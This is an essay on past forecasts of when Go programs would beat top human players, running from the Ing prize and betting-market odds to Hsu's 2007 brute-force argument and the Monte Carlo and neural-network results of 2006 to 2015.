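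The smaller prizes are more useful because they produced a series of results against opponents of roughly the same strength. In 1994 the program Go Intellect lost all three of its games with a 15-stone handicap, according to the British Go Association. Handtalk won two of three with 13 stones in 1995 and two of three with 11 in 1997, a drop of one stone a year. At that rate, a program would play the trainees even in 2008 and match a 9-dan professional three years later, in 2011.

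That forecast would have been about five years too early, but far better than Hut's. Two points are weak evidence of a trend, however, and the next attempt did not fit it. The Many Faces of Go lost all three games at 9 stones in 1998. Six games between trainees and a program they hardly knew are also weak evidence of how it would do once opponents had learned its habits.

Accounts differ on when the offer ended. According to the British Go Association and computer-go.info, the sponsorship stopped after the 2001 tournament. The University of Alberta's *Computer Go Tournament Results* puts the last Ing tournament in Guiyang, China, in 2000, which agrees with the expiry date in Johnson's article. The same table lists a different tournament in Guiyang in 2001, so someone may have confused the two. Either way, the offer ended well before programs began to improve quickly.

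### A price of 60 per cent

Three weeks after The New York Times printed Hut's remark, Finney (1997), in *Re*, reported a very different estimate in an online discussion. Another participant had pointed out that, after Kasparov's defeat, people had named Go and Othello as games in which humans still had a commanding lead, and that a computer had just beaten the Othello world champion six times in a row. He asked how long humans would keep their lead in Go. Finney cited the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game based on a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson. Its users could bet on whether a computer would become Go champion before 2020, and on 20 August 1997 the odds stood at about 60%.

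In a prediction market, people trade claims that pay one unit if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If a claim costs 0.60, people who think the event is more than 60% likely have good reason to buy, and those who think it is less likely have good reason to sell. The price settles where the two sides balance.

Finney thought the price was pessimistic. He reasoned that by 2020 computers would surely be much more powerful and artificial intelligence more advanced, so if traders still saw a 40% chance of failure, they could not expect a computer champion soon. The price was still more optimistic about computers than Hut's estimate.

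The price implies a rough date. If computers had the same chance p of taking the title in every year from August 1997 to the end of 2019, about 22.4 years, then a 40% chance of failure means that (1 − p)^22.4 = 0.4. That makes p about 4% a year, and the cumulative chance of success reaches 50% in mid-2014. A constant chance is unrealistic, because no program of 1997 could have won the title the following year. If the yearly chance instead starts at zero and grows steadily, the cumulative chance reaches 50% in early 2017. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol between those two dates.

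The forecast is less impressive than it sounds, for several reasons. The traders used play money, so a bad bet could hurt only their standing in the game. Someone who thought the price was wrong had little reason to correct it, since that meant tying up points for more than twenty years when other claims would be settled within months. People who joined an online betting game in 1997 were probably more hopeful about computers than the general public. One event can't show that a price of 60% was well judged, because that price implied a 40% chance that the event would not happen. Finney recorded the price on only one day, so his message does not show whether traders changed their minds as Go programs improved.

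Even so, in the summer of 1997 some people who had thought about the question believed a computer would more likely than not become champion within 23 years. This is hard to reconcile with Johnson's later statement that the prevailing wisdom was that it would take a century.

### The show of hands in 2012

In June 2012, an audience of computer scientists in San Francisco gave what looks like one of the most pessimistic answers on record, although Go programs had improved steadily for several years and Zen had already beaten Tromp. They were at the Turing centenary celebration of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society that presents the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. During one panel, the moderator asked Ken Thompson, a Turing laureate who co-created the Unix operating system and was a pioneer of computer chess, whether Go was now within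 reach of computers.

Thompson had begun by recalling a computer chess championship around 1980, where the organisers asked participants when a machine would beat the world champion. Most said the next year or within five years, which Thompson called far too optimistic. He didn't think anyone could say "never", because faster computers kept playing better chess. But for Go, he said he would predict "way, way out".

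The moderator then polled the audience by a show of hands, starting at a hundred years and counting down in steps of ten. About 4% raised their hands at ninety years. New hands went up at fifty, and a fair number at ten. When he asked who expected it in less than ten years, one man raised his hand and the audience laughed. The man cited recent advances such as the analysis of facial expressions, and said that Go was a human problem as well as a logical one. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol three years and nine months after the poll.

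In a later retelling, 33 Turing laureates all failed to foresee the result. Communications of the ACM's *In Honor of Alan Turing* counts 32 laureates, not 33, among roughly 1,050 people at the event, or about 3%. The moderator polled everyone present, few of whom are likely to have followed Go programs, since the programme covered every branch of computing and Google, Intel and Microsoft had paid for students' travel and lodging. Nobody recorded which laureates were in the room for the question or how any of them voted. The one man who chose the last option, less than ten years, was apparently not a laureate, so the claim may be literally true of that vote, but Thompson is the only laureate whose opinion is known.

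The question was also ambiguous, because "ninety years" could mean "within ninety years" or "about ninety years from now". If everyone had understood it the first way, anyone who raised a hand at fifty would already have raised it at ninety. Some hands first went up at fifty, which suggests that at least some people understood it the second way. Others may have raised their hands at ten to mean "ten years or less" and then seen no reason to vote again. If so, the single hand at the end badly undercounts the people who were right. Even someone who meant "about ten years" was only six years off.

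Many people never raised a hand. They may have thought computers would need more than a century to master Go, had no opinion, or not wanted to share their opinion in front of a thousand colleagues.

Thompson's story had warned everyone against optimism just before they voted, and the count started with the most distant dates. His own record in chess does not really support the warning. He had predicted that a computer would beat the human champion by 2011, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. His forecast was fourteen years too late, an error about as large as that of the colleagues he was laughing at, whose forecasts were about twelve to sixteen years too early.

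The episode is still evidence that Thompson, a well-known computer scientist with long experience of game programs, expected a very long wait, and that almost nobody in a large and well-informed audience was willing to say publicly that it would be short. The audience in San Francisco had little to judge by except Thompson's opinion, whereas hyperpape, writing on the Go forum five months earlier, had argued from four years of measured progress.

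### A question that opened after the answer existed

On 22 December 2015, Adrian (2015) posted the question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* on the forecasting site Metaculus. 131 people gave forecasts, and the site shows a community estimate of 90%. The question resolved as "yes" on 15 March 2016.

The dates make this forecast less impressive. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the result private until 27 January 2016, and Metaculus accepted forecasts until 1 March. Users who answered in the last five weeks knew about the match and only had to judge whether a program would beat a professional again before the end of the year. The estimates from before the announcement would be a real test of what people expected, but the final 90% combines them with the later ones.

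## Feng-hsiung Hsu's 2007 argument for brute force

Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, argued ten years after the machine beat Kasparov that the same approach would work for Go. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, October 2007), he wrote that engineers could use brute force to build "a world-champion-level Go machine" within ten years. He was then organising a student project at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing to test the idea. Unlike Hut and Levy, who had given a date with little supporting calculation, Hsu showed enough of his calculation for a reader to find the steps on which his date depended.

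Hsu began with the history of chess programs. Until the late 1970s, most of them used selective search, examining only the moves a person might consider, and none played better than an ordinary tournament player. Then David Slate and Larry Atkins wrote Chess 4.x, which examined every move. They believed it played at 1400 to 1600 on the US rating scale, but on a supercomputer it won a tournament of players rated 1800 to 2000. Later measurements showed that each extra ply, or single move by one side, added 200 to 300 points, enough to win about four games in five against the shallower version. Hsu thought the leading Go programmers, who all belittled brute force, were repeating the chess experts' mistake, but he gave no similar measurements for Go.

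### Shrinking the tree

Deep Blue searched every variation 12 plies deep, and selected lines to 40 plies or more. Hsu aimed for the same 12 plies in Go because he assumed that top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players. A full 12-ply search has about 10^19 end positions in chess, with 38 choices a turn (38^12), and about 4 × 10^27 in Go, with 200 choices a turn (200^12).

Alpha-beta search reduces these numbers to about their square roots. That leaves 38^6, or 3 billion, in chess (Hsu gives 4 billion) and 200^6, or 6.4 × 10^13, in Go, about 21,000 times as many. Hsu put the ratio at a million, apparently because he took Go to offer nearly ten times as many moves as chess, and 10^6 is a million. By his own figures, Go offers only about five times as many moves. *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*, Reliable Plant's news summary of the article, gives six times.

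The square-root reduction also assumes perfect move ordering, according to Mediocre Chess' *Null-moves*, a chess programmer's guide. Ordering Go moves that well would require most of the judgement that Go programs lacked.

To close the rest of the gap, Hsu relied on null-move pruning. Suppose a chess program is examining a line in which it has just won the opponent's queen, and the opponent has replied. Before searching all its own next moves, the program tries passing and searches two or three plies less deeply than usual. If it is still far ahead after giving up a turn, a real move should do at least as well, so it drops the line. It can apply the same test again within the shallower search, which makes the pruning recursive.

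Hsu estimated that recursive null-move pruning, combined with alpha-beta, cuts the effective number of choices per move to about its fourth root. In Go, that leaves 3.8 choices instead of 200, fewer than the 6.2 that alpha-beta alone leaves in chess. A 12-ply search then has 200^3, or 8 million, end positions. In chess, null-move pruning can make a program misjudge positions where every legal move does harm, because players can't pass. This problem doesn't arise in Go, where passing is always allowed.

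### The cost of judging each position

The program also had to judge each end position. Hsu estimated that finding out whether a single group was alive could require searching 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. A game may have more than ten such groups at once, each affecting its neighbours. Searching all the combinations could require examining a million to the tenth power positions.

His remedy was to store results. A human player works out whether a group is alive, remembers the answer and doesn't check again without good reason. A program could do the same by recording which points each answer depended on and reusing the answer elsewhere in the search tree until a move touched one of those points. When chess programmers tried this, the tree became three or four times smaller, but the bookkeeping slowed the program by the same factor. Hsu expected a better result in Go because most fights stay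 in a small part of the board. He thought it "conceivable" that the program could then judge a whole position with the computation needed for one group.

Deep Blue had needed 480 custom processors to search 200 million positions a second. Hsu argued that a single modern chip could be more than 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, that using 480 such chips would add at least another factor of 100, and that ten years of progress would add a third factor of 100. Together, the three factors would make a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. The last factor requires speed to double every 18 months, since doubling every two years would give a factor of only 32.

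The table, based on Hsu's figures, shows how many times as fast as Deep Blue a machine would have to be to search 12 plies of Go in the time Deep Blue needed for 12 plies of chess.

| Pruning | End positions | Speed needed at 1,000 positions per judgement | Speed needed at 1,000,000 positions per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta only | 6.4 × 10^13 | 21 million times | 21 billion times |
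| Alpha-beta and recursive null-move | 8 million | 3 times | 2,700 times |

If everything worked, Hsu needed far less than a million-fold increase. The most demanding case in the bottom row requires about half a trillion positions a second, close to the trillion that he said would be enough, based on "gut feeling". He thought university students could build such a machine from cheap programmable chips.

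Without null-move pruning, the machine Hsu projected for 2017 would have been between 21 and 21,000 times too slow. If computer speed doubled every 18 months, a fast enough machine would have arrived between 2024 and 2039. His ten-year forecast therefore depended on null-move pruning working in Go.

### What Go programmers had already tried

When Shriver posted a link to the article on the computer-go mailing list, several programmers replied that they had tested null moves. Erik van der Werf had done many experiments with them in his program Magog, and they made the search tree significantly smaller but consistently made the program play worse. Magnus Persson's program Viking searched deeper with them but never seemed to get stronger, though he said he might have had a bug. Don Dailey, who had worked on both chess and Go programs, found that they hurt his program only somewhat, since the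 smaller tree partly made up for the poorer search.

Dailey blamed the reduced search depth. He wrote that threats in Go tend to be indirect and distant, so a shallow search after a pass doesn't reveal what the opponent gains from the free move. A very good evaluation function that detected urgent threats might fix this, but he doubted it.

Eric Boesch gave a reason to expect little pruning even if the program judged every position correctly. He estimated that in roughly the first 20 moves, an average move is worth more than two-thirds of the best one. A player who makes average moves therefore loses less than a third of a move each turn and needs at least three turns, or six plies counting the replies, to fall a whole move behind. Only then can the opponent pass without falling behind. The pruning therefore removes little in the first half of a 12-ply search, and near the bottom of the tree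 there is little left to prune.

A poster called diep disagreed, writing in *Null move in PV*, a thread on a chess programming forum, that the trick works excellently in Go. Also, nobody had tested it on hardware like Hsu's or together with his stored results. Still, the reported trials cast doubt on the step his predicted date depended on most.

The programmers also doubted that a program could judge groups with so little computation. Benjamin Teuber complained on the list that Hsu had completely neglected the difficulty of finding out which groups live. This is unfair, since much of Hsu's article is about that difficulty. *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a Numenware blog post, has a better version of the objection, which is that judging a Go position means solving a problem about as hard as the original one. Local fights also affect each other so much that keeping track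 of which stored answers are still valid would take a lot of time.

Boesch's example was a single black stone in the centre of an empty board. Any player knows that it can live, but he bet that nobody would prove it within five years, even with a computer. He had seen the same difficulty in MadLab, a program for solving local problems. It found the clever move that a human would call the solution, then got stuck proving that the stones it had cut off were dead. A glance, or 100 Monte Carlo simulations, might give the right answer in such positions.

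He also mentioned Suzie, the closest thing in the discussion to a test of Hsu's whole plan. Chrilly Donninger, a top chess programmer, and the Go programmer Peter Woitke wrote it in the style of a chess program. Boesch said it was about 600 rating points below the best programs on a 9 × 9 board and expected it to do even worse on the full board.

### The argument over Monte Carlo

Hsu knew that Monte Carlo methods, which rely on playouts, had recently done well on the 9 × 9 board, but he had a hunch that they "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans on the full board. Chris Fant quoted this on the list and wrote that it made Hsu less credible.

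Dailey called Monte Carlo the best method available and the most likely way forward, citing evidence that each doubling of computer speed had so far raised ratings by a nearly constant amount, on the full board as well as the small one. Steve Uurtamo replied that the tests covered only weak play, that almost any curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and that the programs still had some 15 stones to gain. Dailey answered that for decades people had expected chess programs to stop gaining from faster computers soon, but that the gains had always continued.

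This was Hsu's argument from chess, applied to a method already supported by some measurements in Go. Knowledge-based programs had no such prospects. Fotland told the list that version 11 of The Many Faces of Go searched one ply ahead on the whole board, ran local searches of about 200 positions each, and would not use any extra time.

Fotland, who in 1997 had called brute force worthless for Go, had doubts about Monte Carlo programs too. He had watched MoGo, one of the strongest, play greedily for territory on the full board and leave many weaknesses. A knowledge-based program had few rules for such strange moves and was likely to answer badly, but he expected a person to find and exploit the weaknesses. Results against other programs would therefore overstate MoGo's strength. He added that Monte Carlo programs would improve much faster than traditional ones because they could use more computing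 power.

The first half of this was corrected about three hours later. Boesch pointed out that on KGS, playing mostly against people, MoGo was rated 2 to 3 kyu and another Monte Carlo program, Crazy Stone, 2 kyu. Fotland put his own program at around 4 to 6 kyu and agreed that the other two were already stronger against humans.

Dailey was right about the method, but his forecast of the date was inaccurate. He guessed that a program would take "a few decades" to beat the top players, probably with a new technique. Uurtamo thought professional play was "way, way out of bounds".

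On the technology site Slashdot, in the comments on prostoalex's *Cracking Go* (2007), a reader called asparagus came close on both counts. He estimated that Monte Carlo programs played at dan level on the small board and needed about 32 times as much computing power, or five doublings, to do so on the full one. He thought it "not unreasonable" that programs would be seriously challenging the masters within a decade. However, his calculation only supports an amateur dan grade by about 2015, and the further progress to master level was a guess.

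### The date and the method

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol eight years and five months after Hsu's article. His date was also correct if judged by the match against Ke Jie in May 2017, with about five months to spare. The forecast was bold, since Tian (2016), in *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo*, recorded that people had expected programs to need at least 10 to 30 years to close the gap with top professionals. Hsu's confidence is harder to judge, because he ended by writing that it "remains to be seen" whether the student projects would lead to a champion in the next decade, and that he wouldn't bet against it. GoBase's *News archive* (2007), a Go news page, quoted this cautious ending when it reported the article.

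Hsu had predicted a champion within ten years "based on the same method" as Deep Blue, and taken literally, that forecast failed. In July 2014, *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, published in IEEE Spectrum like Hsu's article, said the best solution was to skip evaluation entirely and use Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo combined that search with neural networks, which Hsu's calculation did not include. Fortune (2016) reported David Silver's explanation that the program looked a few moves ahead instead of cataloguing every move.

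Hsu deserves only modest credit for the date alone, because "within ten years" is a popular forecast. His article opens with Herbert Simon, who made that forecast for chess in 1957 and was off by thirty years. Someone who had made it for Go every year from 1990 would have been wrong until 2006 and right from then on, without learning anything. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, gave a similar estimate in 2014, which was far too long by then.

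But parts of Hsu's reasoning did not depend on null moves or stored results, and applied equally well to Monte Carlo programs. He expected computers to keep getting faster, he thought a method that turned speed into strength would overtake hand-written rules, and he noticed that Go experts were dismissing search much as chess experts once had. These were good reasons to expect a champion program sooner than most people did.

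Hsu's mistake about the method would have mattered most to anyone updating his forecast. A reader in 2010 who trusted the article would have looked for special-purpose chips and for Go programs that used null-move pruning successfully. Finding neither, the reader would have pushed the date back, even though Monte Carlo programs were then improving by about a stone a year.

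## Experiments on Monte Carlo tree search and neural networks, 2006 to 2015

Before 2006, forecasters knew how weak Go programs were and how large the game was, but they had little evidence of how fast a program could improve. With Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), programmers could get some of this evidence by doubling a program's playouts and measuring the gain, or by collecting positions the method got wrong and checking whether extra playouts helped. From 2014 they could also measure how much of an expert's judgement a neural network had learned from game records.

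### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Playouts are older than MCTS. In 1993 Bernd Brügmann's program Gobble simulated many random games from the current position and rated each move by how often it led to a win. According to *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* (Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud, 2013), Gobble was much weaker than the knowledge-based programs of its time, and few people followed up the idea for several years. Plain averages treat the opponent as a random player, so a move that loses to one correct reply can look excellent because a random opponent rarely plays that reply.

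In 2006 Rémi Coulom combined playouts with a tree that stores their results. His program Crazy Stone won the 9 × 9 event at that year's Computer Olympiad in Turin. *Parallel Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, a later thesis, calls this win the method's breakthrough. Coulom also coined the name "Monte Carlo tree search" (Chessprogramming wiki, *Go*, 2018).

The program starts with a tree that holds only the current position and repeats four steps until its time runs out. In the selection step, it walks down the tree, picking the move with the highest score at each turn, until it reaches a position with a move it has not yet tried. In the expansion step, it adds the position after that move to the tree. It then runs a playout from that position to the end of the game. In the last step, it updates the tree by adding one visit to every move on the path and one win to the moves of the side that won.

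Most programs took their selection score from a rule that Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006:

score = win rate + c·√(ln N / n)

N is the number of playouts that have passed through the position, n is the number that continued with the move in question, and c is a constant the programmer chooses. The win rate favours moves that have done well so far. Because the square root shrinks as n grows, it favours moves the program has rarely tried.

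Suppose c = 1 and a position has had 100 playouts. Move A has won 36 of 60, a win rate of 0.60, and its square-root term is √(4.605/60) = 0.28, so it scores 0.88. Move B has won 22 of 40, a win rate of 0.55, but its square-root term is √(4.605/40) = 0.34, so it scores 0.89. The program searches B next, although A has the higher win rate. If B loses that playout, its score falls to 0.87 and the program goes back to A. If B wins, its score rises to 0.90 and the program tries it again.

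The program uses the same rule for the opponent's moves. Once a strong reply starts to win, the program keeps choosing it, which lowers the win rate of the move it refutes. This corrects the main fault of Gobble's averages. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move with the most visits, since a high win rate from a few playouts may be luck.

A Go position can have hundreds of legal moves, so collecting useful figures for each one takes a long time. Many programs used a shortcut called RAVE (rapid action value estimates), which counts a playout's result toward a move if the same player made that move at any later point in the playout. This gives quick estimates for many moves at once, and the program relies on them less as direct results come in. RAVE fails when a move is good now but bad later. Couëtoux and colleagues give a position in which the program Fuego missed the only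 winning move because many playouts filled a nearby point first, which made the move a blunder.

They also thought the selection rule mattered less for strength than the Go knowledge that programmers added to the tree and the playouts. MCTS could run without such knowledge, but the strongest programs used a lot of it. For a forecaster, this meant faster computers would account for only part of the progress.

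### What a doubling was worth

Programmers usually measured gains in Elo, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games, a 200-point lead about 76%, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

In January 2007 Don Dailey reported on tests between versions of his own program that differed mainly in how many playouts they ran. Each doubling of the playouts added about 200 Elo points, up to the tens of thousands he had tested. In another set of tests he saw some sign that the gain was shrinking slightly at the highest playout counts, but he had too few games to be sure and thought a firm answer would take many months of computing time.

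His critics had a theoretical reason to expect less. One member of the computer-go mailing list argued that extra time helps only if it buys extra depth, and that doubling the time adds log 2 / log b moves of depth when there are b choices a turn. He reckoned that if a doubling is worth 100 points in chess, it should be worth 43 in Go, though the formula gives about 64 with the usual averages of 35 choices in chess and 250 in Go. Even on this argument, a doubling still helps in Go, but somewhat less than in chess. Johnson, Reiss and Myers had all estimated how long a Go program would need to search as deeply as Deep Blue, which is a much harder requirement than gaining some strength from each doubling.

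According to another message on the list, an MCTS program needed about 32 times as much time per move on the full board as on the 9 × 9 board to keep the same win rate against the knowledge-based program GNU Go. That is five doublings, the figure a Slashdot reader used in his 2007 forecast.

The team behind MoGo was also optimistic. Its leader, Olivier Teytaud, wrote in a chapter with Couëtoux and Müller that more playouts and larger trees made programs stronger "with no apparent upper limit" in games as complex as Go. They also warned that running more playouts from a single position soon stops helping, so the gain depends on using earlier results to grow the tree. In 2012 Sylvain Gelly, David Silver and five colleagues wrote in *The grand challenge of computer Go* that MCTS programs were "beginning to challenge top professional players".

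Coulom was more cautious. In *Go questions*, a discussion on a chess programming forum, he cited Dailey's 2008 scaling study of 9 × 9 Go as evidence of diminishing returns. He added that the study included only games between computers, and guessed that the returns diminished even more against people, though he had very little data.

Two later sets of tests allow a rough estimate of how much MCTS programs gained from each doubling of playouts on the full board. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) played a neural network that did no search against the MCTS program Pachi. Pachi won 53% of the games with 10,000 playouts a move and 89% with 100,000, a gain of about 345 Elo points over 3.3 doublings, or about 104 per doubling. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) ran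 the same comparison with three stronger networks, and their results imply a gain for Pachi of 89 to 99 points per doubling. Estimates for Fuego range from 40 to 106 points, but some rest on few games.

These figures are about half of Dailey's, but the programs, opponents and numbers of playouts differed, so this is only weak evidence that the gain shrank. The figures are more useful than Dailey's for forecasting, because they cover the full board and Pachi's opponent was a different kind of player.

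Coulom estimated in the same discussion that the best programs needed about five handicap stones against professionals, a gap of more than 1,000 Elo points. At 100 points per doubling in speed, closing that gap with faster hardware alone would take ten doublings, or 15 years at one doubling every 18 months, and longer if the gains were smaller against people. But programs had been gaining about one stone a year since 2006, or roughly 200 points, and faster hardware would account for only about 67 of those points. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from better software, which a forecast based only on the scaling studies would have left out.

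The Chessprogramming wiki quotes Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who wrote the Go program Leela, as saying in June 2010 that Monte Carlo tree search had brought "the simple, brute force methods for chess to Go". He predicted that programs would eventually surpass humans with faster hardware and "further software tweaks", but gave no date.

### Why gains against programs may not carry over to people

When a program plays a copy of itself with half as many playouts, both sides use the same rules in their playouts and misjudge the same positions. If both rate a safe group as in danger, neither can exploit the other's error. The copy with more playouts wins because the extra search removes other kinds of mistakes. A person who understands the group's real status can steer towards that sort of position in every game, where extra playouts may not help the program.

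In July 2010 the Fuego team entered an experimental version at a competition in Barcelona. Müller (2010), in *Fuego-GB Prototype at the Human machine competition in Barcelona 2010*, examined its games and found several errors of this kind. Its 9 × 9 game as White against Chun-Hsun Chou, a 9-dan professional, depended on a capturing race, in which two groups without two eyes try to capture each other and the faster one lives. At move 46 Fuego estimated its chance of winning at 67% after 10 million playouts. Up to move 50, White got the key point in all of Fuego's main lines of play. Chou took that point at move 51, and the estimate fell to 45%. Five moves later it rose to 56%, for no reason that Müller could see, but Fuego lost the game.

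In a game on a 13 × 13 board, Fuego was hopelessly behind as Black by move 117, with about 18 points to White's 26½. After more than 3 million playouts, it still estimated its chance of winning at 60%. Müller scored each point of the board by who ended up with it in the playouts, from +1 for always Black to −1 for always White. Some white stones in the bottom left were completely safe and should have scored −1, but they scored +0.25, which means Black captured them in more than half the playouts. He then reran the position with 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million playouts. More playouts improved the estimates for a fight in the top left but not for the stones in the bottom left.

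Müller traced one playout to see what was going wrong. Playing at random, White twice filled part of its own eye space and lost a whole group that any competent player would have saved. Both sides handled several similar fights correctly in the same playout, but White's earlier mistakes had already turned a lost game for Black into a win.

He had long had a fix for a related weakness in how Fuego handled seki, a position in which two groups both live because neither side can attack without losing its own stones. The fix greatly improved Fuego's play in seki but slightly reduced the program's overall strength, so the team left it out. Programmers who measure overall strength mainly in games against other programs will tend to reject such fixes, even when a person could exploit the weakness.

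### Testing ten programs

In 2013 Huang and Müller examined whether other programs shared Fuego's faults. For *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*, they tested ten leading programs on 9 × 9 positions, repeatedly doubling the playouts from 1,000 to 128,000. They concentrated on seki and a problem they called "two safe groups", and left capturing races for later work.

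In each of the 15 two-group positions, White had two groups that a low-ranking dan player could easily keep alive, so Black was lost. However, these groups often died in playouts. A perfect program would put Black's chance of winning at 0%. Huang and Müller counted an answer as correct if the program put it at or below a threshold of 30%, 40% or 50%. They also made two easier versions of each position by adding stones to make one of White's groups solid, which left only one fight to judge.

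Seven of the programs could output their winning chances. Most of these failed more than half of the two-group positions even at the 50% threshold. At 30%, Fuego solved none of the positions, even with 128,000 playouts. Many programs did much better when one group was solid, because tree search could often resolve a single fight. Zen did best by far and solved most of the two-group positions. Its developers had not published their methods, but they had described its playouts as slow and full of Go knowledge.

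Results were similar on the 33 seki positions. Zen and Steenvreter solved all 33 at their best settings, The Many Faces of Go solved 32, and Crazy Stone solved 30. All four used a lot of Go knowledge. Fuego, with no knowledge of seki in its playouts, failed about half. Extra playouts generally helped only slightly, though the program Aya improved from 27 correct answers to 32.

### A worked example

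Suppose that each of White's two groups survives in 60% of playouts, independently of the other, and that White needs both to win. White then wins 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% of playouts, though the right answer is 100%. With 1,000 playouts, the estimate will usually fall between 33% and 39%, and with 100,000, between 35.7% and 36.3%. More playouts reduce the random variation but don't bring the estimate closer to 100% on average.

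To correct the error, the tree has to grow until it contains White's correct replies. If one fight takes six moves to settle, with five plausible choices at each move, there are 5^6 = 15,625 sequences, which a search can cover quickly. With two fights, the players can switch between them, so the tree needs to go twelve moves deep with ten choices at each move. That makes 10^12 sequences, 64 million times as many, which would take about 26 doublings of computing power to cover in the same time. MCTS does not examine every sequence. If it saves as much work as alpha-beta search at its best, both numbers shrink to their square roots, and the second search is 8,000 times as large as the first. That is 13 doublings, or almost 20 years at 18 months per doubling.

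A programmer could get most of the same improvement with a rule that makes White's playout moves protect the groups. If each group then survived 95% of the time, White would win 90% of the playouts.

In 2013, a forecaster could reasonably have concluded that the scaling studies probably overstated how fast programs would gain on people, especially on the full board, where there are often more than two fights at once. But Zen's results showed that better judgement in the playouts could fix errors that faster hardware barely reduced, so the limits of extra playouts were no reason to expect progress to stop. It was not yet clear whether programmers would have to write all that judgement by hand.

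### Networks that predict expert moves

A program that predicts expert moves well can help a search by selecting which moves to try first. Researchers tested such programs, including Microsoft's 2006 program, by counting how often the first choice matched a strong player's move in games left out of the training data. By 2014 most of these programs used shape patterns and hand-made features. Coulom had reached a match rate of 35% in 2007, and the best result by 2014 was about 41%, on games by strong amateurs.

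A convolutional neural network learns its own patterns. It passes small grids of numbers, called filters, over the board, so it can recognize a shape elsewhere after learning it in one place. Each layer of filters takes the previous layer's output as input, which lets later layers respond to larger and more complicated arrangements of stones. The last layer gives every point on the board a probability of being the expert's next move.

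In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair trained two-layer convolutional neural networks to predict the moves of professional Go players. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014) reports that one of these networks predicted 34.6% of moves and a combination of several predicted 36.9%. When Sutskever and Nair removed both players' previous moves from the input, a network's accuracy fell from 34.6% to 21.8%. It seems to have relied heavily on players' tendency to answer near the last move, which helps to predict moves but is a poor basis for choosing them. The networks could not play Go at any reasonable level.

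The networks were tiny, so this was weak evidence that networks were a dead end. In an undergraduate thesis, *Move Prediction in the Game of Go*, Harrison (2010) observed that a network for judging Go positions would need many neurons, and many layers to capture how distant stones affect each other. By 2012, image recognition researchers had shown that large, deep networks could be trained and worked far better than older methods.

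Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey, of the University of Edinburgh, applied the idea to Go in December 2014. They trained an eight-layer network on about 15 million positions, which took four days on one graphics card. They withheld the previous moves from the network so that it had to predict the next one from the stones on the board. It predicted 41.1% of moves in professional games and 44.4% in games by strong players on KGS.

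The network also played well without looking ahead. It won 86% or 87% of its games against GNU Go under Chinese rules, depending on the training data, and 12% to 14% against Fuego at ten seconds a move. Clark and Storkey rated GNU Go at 6 to 8 kyu and Fuego at 2 to 3 kyu under these conditions, and so estimated their network at 4 to 5 kyu, roughly five grades stronger than Microsoft's 10-kyu program of 2006. They also reported that larger networks were more accurate in almost all cases, and that running time had been their main limit.

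### Maddison and colleagues' deeper network

Less than two weeks later, Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Sutskever and David Silver published results for a network with 12 layers. Huang, also known as Shih-Chieh Huang, had tested the limits of MCTS with Müller, and he and Silver now worked at DeepMind. The four trained the network on about 27 million positions from KGS, with the rank of the player who made each move as an input. When the network played, they set the rank to the maximum so that it would imitate the strongest players.

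The network predicted 55.2% of moves. Huang, an amateur 6 dan, predicted 52% on a random sample of the same positions, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Similar accuracy does not imply similar playing strength, because an expert who misses the recorded move usually picks another good one, while a network may choose a move that loses a large group.

Maddison and colleagues also tested smaller networks against GNU Go. The last column of the table converts their win rates to Elo points.

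| Layers | Filters per layer | Moves predicted | Wins against GNU Go | Elo relative to GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% | −580 |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% | +80 |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% | +290 |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% | +500 |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% | +620 |

From the second row to the last, accuracy rises by only seven points, but strength rises by more than 500 Elo points. The gains in accuracy shrank as the networks grew, so someone who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the method was nearly exhausted. The network did almost as well on new games as on its training games, which led its designers to expect further improvement.

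Without any search, the 12-layer network won 47% of its games against Pachi with 10,000 playouts a move, 11% against Pachi with 100,000, and 46% against MoGo with 100,000. With MCTS added at 100,000 playouts, the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games, a gain of about 325 Elo points. The paper reports no games between the combined program and people.

In December 2014, a forecaster could already see that David Levy's argument for a long wait had failed, because the network had learned good shape, standard openings and local tactics from game records.

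The expert's move was also among the network's ten highest-ranked moves in 94% of positions, so a search could concentrate on ten moves instead of about 250. This was close to the move ordering that Hsu's brute-force plan had needed but lacked. However, a search could not safely discard all the other moves. If each move of a twelve-move sequence has a 94% chance of being in the top ten, the chance that all twelve are is only about 48%.

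The results did not give a date. The network was about as strong as an MCTS program with a modest number of playouts, and the published gain from adding search was worth less than two stones on Coulom's scale. A sensible forecaster would have shortened a ten-year estimate considerably but would have struggled to defend a forecast of fifteen months.

### Tian and Zhu's program at the end of 2015

Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu, working at Facebook, published a stronger network in November 2015 and updated their results early the next year. They trained it to predict the next three moves instead of one, hoping to make it learn plans as well as immediate replies. Its accuracy was 57.1%, only about two points better than the DeepMind network's. But their best version won 72.6% of its games against Pachi with 100,000 playouts, where the earlier network had won 11%. The difference is more than 500 Elo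 points, about as much as Pachi gained from five doublings, and it came in little more than a year. (The two teams used slightly different versions of Pachi.)

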